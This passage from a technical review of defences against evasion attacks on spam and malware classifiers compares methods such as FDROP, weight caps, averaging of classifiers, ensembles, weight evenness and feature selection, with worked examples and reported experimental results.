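Globerson and Roweis returned to the method with Choon Hui Teo and Alex Smola in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, a book that Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) edited. The quadratic program is far too big for a realistic vocabulary, so the chapter works with the worst-case loss directly:

1. Using the current weights, find and delete the $K$ largest contributions in every training example.
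2. Calculate the slope of the total loss on these stripped examples. Because the loss is convex, the slope gives a straight-line lower bound on it.
3. Choose new weights that minimise the weight penalty plus $C$ times the highest of all the lower bounds found so far.
4. Stop when the lower bound and the true objective are close enough, and otherwise go back to step 1.

Training in effect repeats the attack on the training set every time the weights change. Each round takes time and memory proportional to $nd$, and in practice a few hundred rounds were enough.

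This made it possible to train on 4,000 emails from one inbox, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words, and to test on 7,500 emails from three other inboxes. FDROP with $K = 14$ classified 86.63% of the emails correctly, against 77.20% for the SVM. This large gain on unaltered emails is good evidence that FDROP copes when one person's mail differs from another's, which is a different problem from resisting an attacker who studies the filter.

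The chapter recommends choosing $K$ by its results on validation data, and using $K = 0$, an ordinary SVM, if that works best. This is reasonable for natural changes in the data but risky for evasion, because a validation set without attacks can't show how many words a future spammer will remove.

In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues placed FDROP in a wider family of methods. An invariance is a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as rotating a digit by a few degrees. The learner considers a set of altered copies of each training example and counts only the loss on the copy where it is highest. For FDROP, the set contains every version of the example with $K$ features deleted. The learner doesn't have to list the copies if there is a fast way to find the one with the highest loss.

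In one variant, the cloud contains every example the adversary can produce by multiplying each feature by a factor between fixed limits. The *Dataset Shift* chapter mentions that this variant did better than both FDROP and an SVM on a spam task. Multiplying zero still gives zero, so it doesn't cover added words either. A cloud that did cover them would contain every version of a spam message with $K$ words inserted or deleted. With binary features, the worst version is again easy to find by sorting the gains $r_i$ from the previous section, and the loss is still convex in the weights. The chapter notes that spammers use good words, but leaves defences against them to extensions of this sort.

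### Putting a cap on every weight

FDROP keeps the SVM's penalty on squared weights, which Dekel and Shamir thought was the wrong penalty for this problem. If one feature matches the label perfectly, a learner with an L2 penalty will probably put most of its weight there and lose nearly all its accuracy when the feature disappears. They limited the L-infinity norm instead, so that no weight could exceed a cap $M$ in absolute value. Weights below the cap incur no penalty, so the learner is free to use every feature that helps. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, the cap also ensures that deleting $N$ of them moves the score by at most $NM$.

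They also gave each feature a value $v_j$ and let the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most $N$. Deleting a high-value feature therefore uses more of this limit. If the total value of all features is $V$, the remaining features always have a total value of at least $P = V - N$. The target margin in training is $R/P$, where $R$ is the total value of the remaining features. With ten features of value 1 and $N = 5$, the target margin is 1 after five deletions and 2 when no features are deleted.

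The result is a linear program with a constraint for every permitted deletion. A duality step like FDROP's shrinks it to a size proportional to $nd$. The smaller program is exact if all values are 0 or 1 and $N$ is a whole number. For other values, if no input has length greater than 1, it overstates the best achievable average loss by at most $M$.

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in the journal version, *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, still needed a server with 16 GB of memory to solve the linear program for MNIST. Their alternative adapts the perceptron, which reads training examples one at a time. The adversary removes the features whose removal does the most harm from each example. If the classifier still has any loss on the remaining features, the learner adds a small multiple of $y_i x_{ij}$ to each of their weights and cuts back any weight that exceeds the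 cap. The final classifier averages the weights over the whole run. This method needs very little memory but was slightly less accurate than the linear program when the adversary deleted features.

Dekel and colleagues proved upper bounds on how often each classifier will fail on new inputs under attack, which Globerson and Roweis had not attempted. The proofs hold even though the adversary makes the test data differ from the training data, because the training loss already includes the adversary's best move. Both bounds loosen with more features and tighten with more training examples. With 206,908 words as features and 4,000 emails as training examples, they would be too loose to be useful.

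To demonstrate the method, Dekel and Shamir made a dataset with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and added two features that copied the label. When one copy was missing at test time, neither the SVM nor the linear program made any errors. When both were missing, the SVM was wrong 47.7% of the time, about as bad as guessing, and the linear program 22% of the time, close to the 20% that the flipped labels make unavoidable. However, the settings strongly favoured the linear program, because Dekel and Shamir gave each copy a value of 10 and set $N$ to 20, exactly enough to delete both.

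They then repeated the random deletion tests on SpamBase and on the digits 4 and 7, and the linear program made fewer errors than Globerson and Roweis had reported for FDROP. Dekel and colleagues also tested an adversary who knows the weights, which is more relevant to evasion. This adversary deletes features one at a time, choosing those that do the most harm per unit of value, until no feature within its limit is worth deleting. Every robust method beat the SVM under this attack on all four datasets tested, so the table compares the new methods with FDROP only.

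| Data | Features | Errors compared with FDROP |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 10 | About the same |
| SpamBase emails | 57 | About the same |
| USPS digits, 45 pairs | 256 | Fewer |
| MNIST digits, 45 pairs | 784 | Fewer |

Dekel and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a classifier that uses all of them still has plenty of information after an attack, while one that uses ten measurements of a tumour has little.

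The digit results depend on the values they assigned to the pixels. A pixel's value reflected how much information it carries about the label, so deleting the most informative pixels used up the most of the adversary's budget. When all pixels had the same value, even a small budget was enough to ruin every classifier they tried on MNIST, including their own. They defend unequal values on the grounds that an engineer could fit sturdier sensors where the important pixels are. That may hold for sensors, but a spammer can misspell an informative word as easily as any other. On SpamBase the values came out nearly equal, so its results are the fairest guide to evasion in the table. There, training against deletion was clearly better than an ordinary SVM, and capping the weights gave no noticeable improvement over FDROP.

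Dekel and colleagues also accept that their adversary doesn't learn. If spammers keep ruining features one by one, the defender will eventually have to design new ones and retrain. They claim that a robust classifier lasts longer before this becomes necessary.

### Training for the average deletion

Training for the worst-case deletion can be overly cautious if features go missing by accident. Filter A's loss is 2 when its strongest word is missing, but averages only 0.4 when one of its five words, chosen at random, is missing.

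van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, train for the average. A simple way to do this is to make many copies of each training example, delete features at random from each copy, and train on all of them. They found formulas for the result of using infinitely many copies, so the learner never has to make any. The squared loss gives the simplest one. Suppose that each feature disappears with probability $q$, and that the survivors grow by a factor of $1/(1-q)$ so that the average input $\tilde{x}$ stays equal to $x$. Then

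$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot \tilde{x} - y)^2\big] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q} \sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

Random deletion therefore acts as a penalty on squared weights, similar to the SVM's ordinary penalty but larger for features that are often present or have large values. In many of the experiments, the best amount of additional L2 penalty was zero because the deletions already served the same purpose. FDROP's loss works differently because it targets the $K$ largest contributions in each example.

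Average-case training often improved accuracy on intact data. On Amazon product reviews it cut errors by up to 22%, with the best results when $q$ was 0.8 or 0.9. Van der Maaten and colleagues also tested it with missing features, training on all 60,000 MNIST images and deleting a share of the pixels in the test images. When half the pixels were missing, it reduced errors, compared with training on the same loss without deletion, by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for an exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss. The logistic version beat FDROP at every level of deletion, and FDROP was only modestly better than an ordinary SVM.

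Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that training for the average case is better than training for the worst case, and they consider worst-case adversaries much rarer in practice. The conclusion seems right for broken sensors, but it doesn't carry over to spam, where an attacker who knows the weights chooses which features to delete. The experiment didn't test such an attacker. It deleted pixels at random, which is what their method trains for, and they tuned the method on validation images with the same share of missing pixels. FDROP also used a different loss function, which may account for part of the gap.

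### When the attacker can set the values

Deletion is a mild form of sparse attack, because an attacker who can choose the new values can usually do more damage with values other than zero.

Dekel and colleagues partly addressed this. In their corruption tests, the adversary chooses which features to corrupt, but the new values are random. If those values average zero, they partly cancel out, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of corrupted features, while the evidence from the intact features grows with their number. With enough redundant features, a classifier can therefore withstand this kind of corruption about as well as deletion, although a real attacker wouldn't let the changes cancel. The experimental results mostly fit this analysis of random corruption, except on the breast tumour data, where ten features were too few and no method clearly outperformed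 the others.

The range of the features determines how much worse a deliberate attacker can do. If they all lie between −1 and 1, $K$ changes can move the score by at most $2K$ times the largest weight, so a cap on the weights still helps. If a feature has no upper limit and a nonzero weight, an attacker can move a linear classifier's score as far as they like by changing that feature alone, however evenly the learner has spread the weight. Something close to this happened with the PDF detectors in the last section, where the attack kept adding the same keyword.

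One remedy is to sort the contributions $w_j x_j$, discard the $K$ largest and the $K$ smallest, and add the bias to the sum of the rest. Statisticians call this trimming. If an attacker gives one feature an extreme value, its contribution falls at one end of the sorted list and the classifier discards it.

If a linear filter would still catch a spam message after losing the $2K$ features that contribute most to its spam score, the trimmed version of that filter catches the message after any $K$ changes, whatever values the attacker picks. This is because changing $K$ contributions can move the value at any position in the sorted list no further than the original values $K$ places away. The attacker therefore can't push the trimmed sum below the sum of the original contributions without the $2K$ largest. A defender could train with FDROP against $2K$ deletions and then trim.

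Filter B illustrates the guarantee. Suppose an attacker changes the value of one word from 1 to −1,000. The ordinary score would fall to about −1,600. The trimmed filter discards that contribution and one of the 1.6s, keeps the other three, and scores 4.8 − 3 = +1.8, so it still blocks the message. Trimming doesn't help Filter A, which would discard its one strong word along with a weak one, score −1.5, and let the spam through even without an attack. Trimming discards accurate evidence along with false evidence, so it works only if the remaining features are enough to classify the message.

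## Do evenly spread weights make evasion harder?

Training against deletion tends to even out the weights as a side effect. A defender can also aim for even weights directly, which is simpler than working out the worst deletion for every training example. SpamAssassin's developers did something similar by hand. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) report in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* that the developers adjusted the weights a learning algorithm had produced because they didn't consider them reliable enough.

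### Counting the changes an attacker needs

Biggio, Fumera and Roli introduced hardness of evasion in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (2009), because researchers had no agreed way to measure how difficult a classifier is to evade. In their view, a designer can increase it by picking features that are hard to alter, or by combining features so that an attacker has to alter many of them. They studied the second approach and assumed, to be safe, that the attacker can alter any feature.

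Their design splits the features among several linear classifiers and flags an email if any one of them flags it, so a spammer has to get past all of them. Zhang and colleagues later described this work as averaging linear classifiers, but the 2009 papers combine the classifiers' outputs with a logical OR. The companion chapter, *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), explains that a weighted sum of linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier, so it would have the same form as the single filter they wanted to outperform.

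Suppose a filter runs six tests worth one point each and flags any email with four or more points. A spam email that triggers all six needs three changes to get through. If the filter instead splits the tests into two groups of three and flags an email when either group reaches two points, the spammer has to bring both groups down to one point, which takes four changes. But the split filter also flags a legitimate email that triggers only two tests if both are in the same group, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-positive rate fixed.

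Biggio and his co-authors first compared a single filter with ensembles of two to five classifiers in a mathematical model with 300 independent tests of equal weight, each triggered by 25% of spam and 15% of legitimate email. They reported that the ensembles were less accurate but harder to evade. Their formulas don't seem to support the claim about evasion when the false-positive rates match. With thresholds of 61 points for a single filter and 26 for each member of an ensemble of three, both designs wrongly flag just under 1% of legitimate email. The formulas then give a hardness of about 15 for the single filter and about 5 for the ensemble. The single filter's equal weights are already as even as they can be, and the ensemble's members need high thresholds to keep false alarms down.

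The ensembles had a clear advantage in the experiment on real email. The experiment used 549 SpamAssassin tests as features, support vector machines as the linear classifiers, and 55,419 test emails from the TREC 2007 collection.

| Filter | Legitimate email flagged | Spam missed | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 |
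| Ensemble of 10 | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 |

The ensemble of three more than doubled the hardness at almost the same false-positive rate, though it missed more spam when nobody was attacking. This is probably because a few strong tests dominated the single classifier. Nine of its features came from SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier and were far more informative than the rest. In the ensembles, the text classifier was only one member, so getting past it wasn't enough to evade the whole ensemble.

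The companion chapter found the same pattern with slightly different settings. When the attacker could change one test result per email, the single classifier missed about 70% of spam, while ensembles of 3 and 11 classifiers missed 35% to 45%.

The chapter also examined filter developers' common habit of adding new tests while keeping the old ones. It used Dalvi and colleagues' game, in which a spammer gains 1 or 5 units from each spam that gets through and loses one unit for each point taken off the score. Disguising a message is therefore worthwhile only if its score is not too far above the threshold. As the filter grew from 119 tests to 619, more spam scored too high to be worth disguising. In the later rounds, the new tests also caught most of the spam that the spammer had disguised to get past the previous version.

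In both papers the attacker changed test results directly, and every result was equally easy to change. Real spammers edit emails instead, and reversing a text classifier's verdict can take dozens of words, while removing a suspicious header might take one edit. A hardness of 3 therefore does not mean that three edits to an email are enough.

### Averaging classifiers and reweighting features

Kolcz and Teo observed that spammers can often guess which words most strongly indicate spam to a filter. A linear classifier gives these words the largest weights, so changing a few of them can be enough to evade it. They proposed reducing the influence of the strongest features and increasing that of the weaker ones, and accepted that this might lower accuracy somewhat on ordinary email.

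One way to spread the weights more evenly is to train many linear classifiers on the same emails, each with a different random subset of the words, and average their weights. When a subset lacks a strong word, the classifier trained on it has to rely on weaker words. Training takes longer, but checking an email does not, because the average is still one linear classifier.

For example, Filter A has one weight of 6 and four of 0.5, with a bias of −3. Suppose training without the strong word gives the other four words a weight of 2 each and the same bias. Averaging the two classifiers gives one weight of 3 and four of 1.25. A spam with all five words still scores 5, but the spammer now has to delete three words instead of one to evade the filter.

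Kolcz and Teo's cheaper method reweights the features and takes at most twice as long to train as an ordinary classifier. A first round of training shows which features would dominate, and a second round uses scaled-down versions of them. Scaling works because of the penalty on squared weights. If the designer multiplies feature $j$ by $s_j$ before training, the learner needs a weight of $w_j / s_j$ to get the same effect as $w_j$ on the original feature. The penalty becomes

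$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{s_j^2}$$

so halving a feature makes it four times as expensive for the learner to rely on it. The learner can still give that feature a large weight if the training data justify the expense.

### Turning evenness into a number

Kolcz and Teo compared weight distributions using $F(k)$, the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the $k$ largest weights. They also proposed a lower bound on robustness under attack. A simple bound of this kind follows from $F(k)$. If features are binary, $k$ changes can lower the score by at most $F(k)$ times the total absolute weight. Filters A and B both have a total absolute weight of 8, so an email that scores at least $8F(k)$ will still be flagged after any $k$ changes.

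| Changes | $F(k)$, filter A | Largest possible drop | $F(k)$, filter B | Largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7500 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8125 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.8750 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.0000 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The spam with all five words scores 5 on each filter. B will always catch it after three changes, but A may miss it after only one.

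Biggio and colleagues condensed the whole curve into the weight-evenness score $E$, which depends only on the sum of these shares and the number of features. For filter A, the five shares add up to 4.375, so $E = \tfrac{2}{4}(5 - 4.375) = 0.3125$. For filter B, they add up to 3, so $E = 1$. The averaged version of filter A scores about 0.78. $E$ is one minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

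### Bagging and random subspaces

Kolcz and Teo's averaging closely resembles the random subspace method, which machine-learning researchers already used to improve accuracy. Bagging, a related technique, gives each classifier all the features but a different random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement. In some samples a strong word looks less useful than in the full training set, which might reduce its average weight. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, ran the first tests of whether these techniques make weights more even and evasion harder. They extended the tests later that year.

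The larger study trained support vector machines and logistic regression on 20,000 emails from TREC 2007, with 20,000 words as features, and tested them on the next 20,000 emails. The table gives the weight evenness of some of the resulting filters.

| Method | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.309 | 0.233 |
| Random subspaces: 5 classifiers, 30% of the words each | 0.258 | 0.192 |
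| Random subspaces: 20 classifiers, 50% of the words each | 0.341 | 0.248 |
| Bagging: 20 classifiers, samples 30% as large as the training set | 0.343 | 0.274 |

The improvements are modest. A small ensemble with small subsets made the weights less even. With five classifiers that each see 30% of the words, about one word in six is in none of the subsets and so gets a weight of zero. With twenty classifiers, fewer than one word in a thousand is left out.

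Spreading the weights more evenly did not reduce accuracy here. Biggio and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, counting only false-positive rates up to 10%, so a perfect filter scores 0.1. Every filter in the table scored at least 0.099 when not under attack, and the bagged filters did slightly better than the single classifiers.

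They then attacked each filter with full knowledge of its weights. Bagging always made both kinds of classifier more robust. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly, except in ensembles of five, but never helped the support vector machine, although its weights sometimes became slightly more even. Biggio and colleagues nevertheless saw a "rather clear correlation" between evenness and robustness across their results.

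Changing fewer than 20 words per email reduced the score of logistic regression to 0.08, with or without an ensemble. Attackers who worked from a scrambled ranking of the words had to change more than 60 to lower the score as far. In this experiment, hiding the order of the weights from the attacker hindered evasion more than evening out the weights did.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

The case for even weights also has a theoretical side. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor proved that penalising the weights is equivalent to training against an adversary who moves the training examples. The adversary has a total budget $c$ to divide among all the examples, and moving example $i$ by $\delta_i$ uses up $\lVert \delta_i \rVert$ of it. If no linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, then

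$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le c} \; \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\,g(x_i + \delta_i)) = \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\,g(x_i)) + c\,\lVert w \rVert_*$$

The dual norm $\lVert w \rVert_*$ is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. The right-hand side is the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights.

Moving example $i$ by $\delta_i$ can raise its loss by at most $\lVert w \rVert_* \lVert \delta_i \rVert$, so using the whole budget $c$ can raise the total loss by at most $c\,\lVert w \rVert_*$. The adversary can always reach this bound. Since the classes are not separable, the classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example already has a positive loss, so using the whole budget to push it further in the wrong direction raises the total loss by $c\,\lVert w \rVert_*$.

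Each way of measuring the attack therefore has its own matching penalty:

| Norm that limits the attack | Matching penalty on the weights | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity: the largest absolute weight | 6.00 | 1.60 |
| L2 | L2: the length of the weight vector | 6.08 | 3.58 |
| L-infinity | L1: the sum of the absolute weights | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The ordinary support vector machine penalises the squared L2 norm, which is equivalent to penalising the L2 norm with an adjusted strength. This penalty therefore suits attacks that make many small changes. An L-infinity penalty, which Dekel and Shamir had used against deletion, suits sparse attacks with a limited L1 size. An L1 penalty, which many designers choose because it sets most weights to zero, suits the opposite kind of attack.

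This theorem explains which penalty to choose but says less about how well the classifier will withstand evasion. Its adversary shares one budget among all the training examples, legitimate ones included, whereas a spammer can change every message up to the same limit. If each example has its own budget $c$, the worst-case loss is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\,g(x_i) + c\,\lVert w \rVert_*)$$

This is no longer a separate penalty, because an email with a high enough score has no loss even after the attack. FDROP's worst-case loss has this form, except that it depends on which words each email contains.

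The L-infinity penalty also fits binary features poorly. An L1 budget of 3 allows an attacker to change one feature by 3, but a feature that records whether a word is present can change by only 1. Three such changes can lower the score by at most the sum of the three largest absolute weights, while the penalty depends only on the largest. A filter with weights of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 has the same L-infinity penalty as one with weights of 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, but three changes can lower the first filter's score by up to 6 and the second's by only up to 5.

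Globerson and Roweis had already objected in 2006 that using regularisation to spread the weights is too generic to provide robustness tailored to the task. A standard penalty treats a word that spammers can easily misspell the same as one they can't do without.

Even so, choosing the right penalty takes little computation and seems to help. In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) aimed to make classifiers more secure without adding computation to training. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, they found that matching the penalty to the attack could greatly improve a linear classifier's security. Security improved further when they treated false alarms and misses as unequally serious errors during training. This changes where the boundary lies as well as how even the weights are, and an attacker has to overcome both.

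### A weight cap for Android malware

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applied the idea to Drebin, a detector that looks for Android malware directly on a phone. Drebin uses static analysis, which means that it examines an app's files without running the app, and feeds the features it finds to a linear classifier. The secure version keeps the support vector machine's usual objective but holds each weight between a lower and an upper limit:

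$$w_j^{\text{low}} \le w_j \le w_j^{\text{high}}$$

As with Dekel and Shamir's cap, if no weight exceeds $M$ in absolute value, an attacker must change at least $g(x)/M$ binary features to move an app with a score of $g(x)$ to the boundary. With a cap of 1.6, an app that scores 5 needs at least four changes.

The upper limit restricts what an attacker gains by removing a suspicious feature, and the lower limit restricts what an attacker gains by adding a harmless-looking one. Malware authors can usually add components to an app more easily than they can remove the ones the malware needs, so it makes sense to keep the lower limit close to zero.

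Tightening the cap on the weights lowers the scores of malicious apps, so it increases $g(x)/M$ only if the learner can make up the difference from other features. If an app has only three suspicious features and the classifier treats an app without any as legitimate, removing those three will always be enough to evade detection, however tight the cap is. The cap made evasion harder and only slightly reduced detection of unaltered malware, although researchers later built working malicious apps that evaded the capped classifier.

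### Two hundred classifiers and almost no correlation

Zhang and colleagues tested the connection between evenness and evasion more directly. Weight evenness can be calculated without simulating an attack, so they wanted to know whether it could stand in for hardness of evasion. They trained 200 linear classifiers, each on a different set of 200 samples, and found almost no correlation between the two measures. They suggest that this is because evenness uses no information about the data apart from the weights.

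Evenness ignores the bias, which also affects how hard a filter is to evade. If Filter B's bias were −7 instead of −3, its weights would still be perfectly even, but the spam with all five words would score 1 instead of 5, and deleting any one word would get it past the filter. The difficulty of evasion depends on both how far the input's score is above zero and how much each change lowers it. A classifier with uneven weights can therefore be harder to evade than a perfectly even one if it gives malicious inputs much higher scores.

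Evenness also counts the weights of words that a particular email doesn't contain, even though they don't affect how that email is classified. A filter could spread its weight evenly over thousands of suspicious words and still be easy to evade if most spam contains only two or three of them. Adding features that never occur in spam would also raise the evenness score, provided that the learner gave them weights similar to the rest.

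How hard a classifier is to evade depends just as much on what the attacker can change. Filter A has a lower evenness score than filter B, but it is harder to evade when the spammer can't delete A's strongest word. If attackers can only add features, as with keywords in PDF files, they can't exploit the positive weights of a linear filter. A classifier with even positive weights and one large negative weight would have a fairly high evenness score, yet an attacker could easily evade it by adding the keyword with the negative weight.

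The correlation test doesn't necessarily contradict the bagging results. Biggio and colleagues compared ensembles with a single classifier trained on the same emails by the same method, which kept much else constant, although bagging may also have improved robustness in ways unrelated to evenness. Zhang and colleagues gave each classifier different training data. With only 200 samples each, the classifiers probably varied considerably in how they scored malicious emails, which could hide an effect of evenness. They also don't report how much evenness varied among the 200 classifiers. If it varied little, a real effect would be hard to see.

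Evening out a filter's weights can therefore make that filter harder to evade, even though evenness is a poor way to choose between filters. The designer of a linear filter with binary features also has little need for a substitute measure such as evenness, because they can calculate hardness exactly by sorting the possible gains for each malicious email. They can leave out any change that the attacker cannot make.

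## Does using fewer features make evasion easier?

Designers of spam filters rarely use every word as a feature. Dropping the less informative words speeds up training and reduces overfitting, and Demontis and colleagues mention mobile and embedded systems as places where sparse weights are useful. Designers normally judge the smaller feature set by its accuracy on unaltered email, so they can miss a large loss of security.

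Suppose filter B's five words always occur together in the training emails. The designer can drop four of them and give the remaining word a weight of 8. Every training email still scores 5 with the words and −3 without them, so the smaller filter is just as accurate on those emails. But a spammer now needs to delete only one word instead of four.

### Swapping one word for another

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) define feature cross-substitution as replacing one feature with another that serves the attacker equally well. For example, a spammer who can no longer write "cash" can write "money", and one who can no longer write "clearance" can misspell it as "claerance". The author of a malicious script can likewise substitute an equivalent command. On a Unix system, "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file.

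The cost function that Lowd and Meek used treats such a swap as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, and so overstates its cost to the spammer. Li and Vorobeychik give each feature $i$ an equivalence class $F_i$ of acceptable substitutes and define the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$ as

$$c(x', x) = \sum_i \; \min_{j \in F_i,\; x'_j \ne x_j} a_i\,|x'_j - x_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ to the attacker. The minimum covers only those members of the class that the attacker has changed, and a class with no changes adds nothing. The table applies both cost functions to an email that contains "cash" but not "money", when the two words form a class and each has an importance of 1.

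| Change | Lowd and Meek's cost | Equivalence-class cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "cash" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "money" and keep "cash" | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "cash" with "money" | 2 | 0 |

Feature selection makes these swaps more useful to a spammer. If a filter has a weight of 2 on "cash" and 1.8 on "money", replacing "cash" with "money" lowers the score by only 0.2. A designer may well drop "money", since it adds little once "cash" is on the list, and then the same swap lowers the score by at least 2. Merging the two words into one feature, one of Li and Vorobeychik's remedies, also shortens the list, but the swap then doesn't lower the score.

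### The best number of features under attack

Li and Vorobeychik tested how the number of features affects error with and without an attacker. They ranked features by the difference between their frequencies in malicious and legitimate examples, then trained four classifiers on the highest-ranked ones: naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine, a nonlinear support vector machine, and a neural network.

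| Data | Training and test examples | Features available | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 and 2,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam email | 1,158 and 289 | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| Web advertisements | 476 and 119 | 200 | 5 to 200 |

The simulated attacker used an extended version of Lowd and Meek's query algorithm. It could make any number of queries, but the cost of its changes was limited. If even the lowest-cost disguise it found exceeded that limit, it sent the original message. In the main Enron tests, the attacker could replace a word with another that differed by at most two letters.

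Li and Vorobeychik report that, without an attack, error was usually lowest with a moderate number of features. Under attack, the lowest error tended to occur with more features, whichever cost function was used. When a large share of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error, and error increased more sharply with larger equivalence classes. They describe evasion as a third source of error, alongside underfitting and overfitting.

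The shift towards more features is the weaker part of this evidence. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, saw no shift in most of the Enron plots. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the error curves were nearly flat, and that they had marked the smallest number of features at which each curve reached its minimum. On a flat curve, a tiny difference in error can change that number a lot. They also said they did not claim the effect was universal, and pointed to one plot, with a cost limit of 5, in which evasion did not seem to affect how many features to keep.

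### Sparse weights against sparse attacks

An L1 penalty sets many weights to zero, so it selects features during training. Fei Wang, Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla examined such penalties in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2014). In the journal version, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, Yin, Wang and colleagues point out that earlier game models of evasion usually let the attacker change every feature at will.

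*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes the 2014 game as a loop in which the attacker alters the malicious examples and the classifier retrains on the altered data, until nothing changes. As the attack grew stronger, classifiers with an L1 penalty lost accuracy more slowly than those with an L2 penalty.

This is surprising, because an L1 penalty suits defence against dense attacks, not sparse ones. The reason may be that the attacker, according to Bao and colleagues, picked the features to change at random. If only 50 of 1,000 features have a nonzero weight, then of ten features changed at random, an average of only 0.5 will affect the score. An attacker who knows the weights would pick all ten from those 50. Bao and colleagues also object that the experiment included no classifier without a penalty. They list the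 paper among those that found feature selection harmful, although the result they describe favours the sparser classifier.

### The argument against unnecessary features

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they use extra features. They compare the classifier with an oracle, the process that determines the true label. For photographs the oracle is a person, and for PDF files it can be a virtual machine that runs the file to check whether it is malicious.

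The classifier and the oracle each turn an input into features before assigning it a label. An attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's label while changing the oracle's features only slightly and keeping the true label the same. Wang, Gao and Qi call a classifier strong-robust if such attacks almost never exist. They prove that, apart from some irregular classifiers, a classifier is strong-robust exactly when any two inputs that are close in the oracle's features are also close in the classifier's.

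One unnecessary feature is enough to violate this condition. A person reading a handwritten digit ignores the background pixels, so an attacker can alter them without changing how the person reads the digit. If the classifier uses those pixels, the altered image may be far from the original in the classifier's feature space and on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Better training doesn't help as long as the classifier uses the unnecessary feature.

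| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the oracle's | Yes | Yes |
| All of the oracle's, plus others | No | Yes |
| Only some of the oracle's | Yes | No |
| Some of the oracle's, plus others | No | No |

On this view, security designers who keep adding features to catch more malware are making their detectors easier to evade. But the condition is all or nothing, so a weight of 0.001 on an irrelevant word breaks it just as a weight of 5 does, even though a binary feature with a weight of 0.001 is almost useless to a spammer.

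For the same reason, Wang, Gao and Qi conclude that the choice of norm doesn't matter if the classifier and the oracle use the same features. Any two norms on the same features differ by at most a constant factor, so a change that shrinks towards zero in one also shrinks towards zero in the other. But that factor can grow with the number of features, which is why an attacker could evade filters A and B with equal ease under L-infinity but not under L1.

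The argument also doesn't justify dropping "money" from a spam filter. A person who reads the email takes the word into account, so it is one of the oracle's features, and the table shows that removing it lowers accuracy. It is hard to know which features are unnecessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes features that are useful for classification but not robust to an attacker's small changes. Removing them makes the classifier less accurate, and training only for accuracy does not penalize using them.

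### Removing features inside a neural network

In *DeepCloak*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) based a defence on this argument. Their method alters each training image to fool the network, then measures how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer changes. It adds up these changes over the training images and permanently sets the features that changed most to zero, which requires no retraining.

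| Network and images | Features removed | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 29.6% → 39.2% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 25.5% → 29.7% | 95.4% → 94.6% |
| VGG network, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 23.6% → 26.3% | 93.6% → 93.4% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 10% | 55.9% → 58.4% | 98.3% → 98.1% |

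The gain on the residual network came from removing about three of its 256 features. With 2% removed, accuracy under attack rose to 42.3%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 91.3%, so at least some of the removed features were necessary. The other networks gained only two to four percentage points. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, called the improvement "not substantial" and noted the loss of accuracy.

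All of these tests used the fast gradient sign attack, which takes one step and changes every pixel by the same amount. Gao and colleagues describe making altered test images and trying them on each network, which suggests that they did not adjust the attack for the missing features. Even a favourable result would be weak evidence about shorter dictionaries, because an attacker can still change every pixel, whereas a spammer gains nothing by changing a word the filter ignores.

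### Keeping only the directions that vary most

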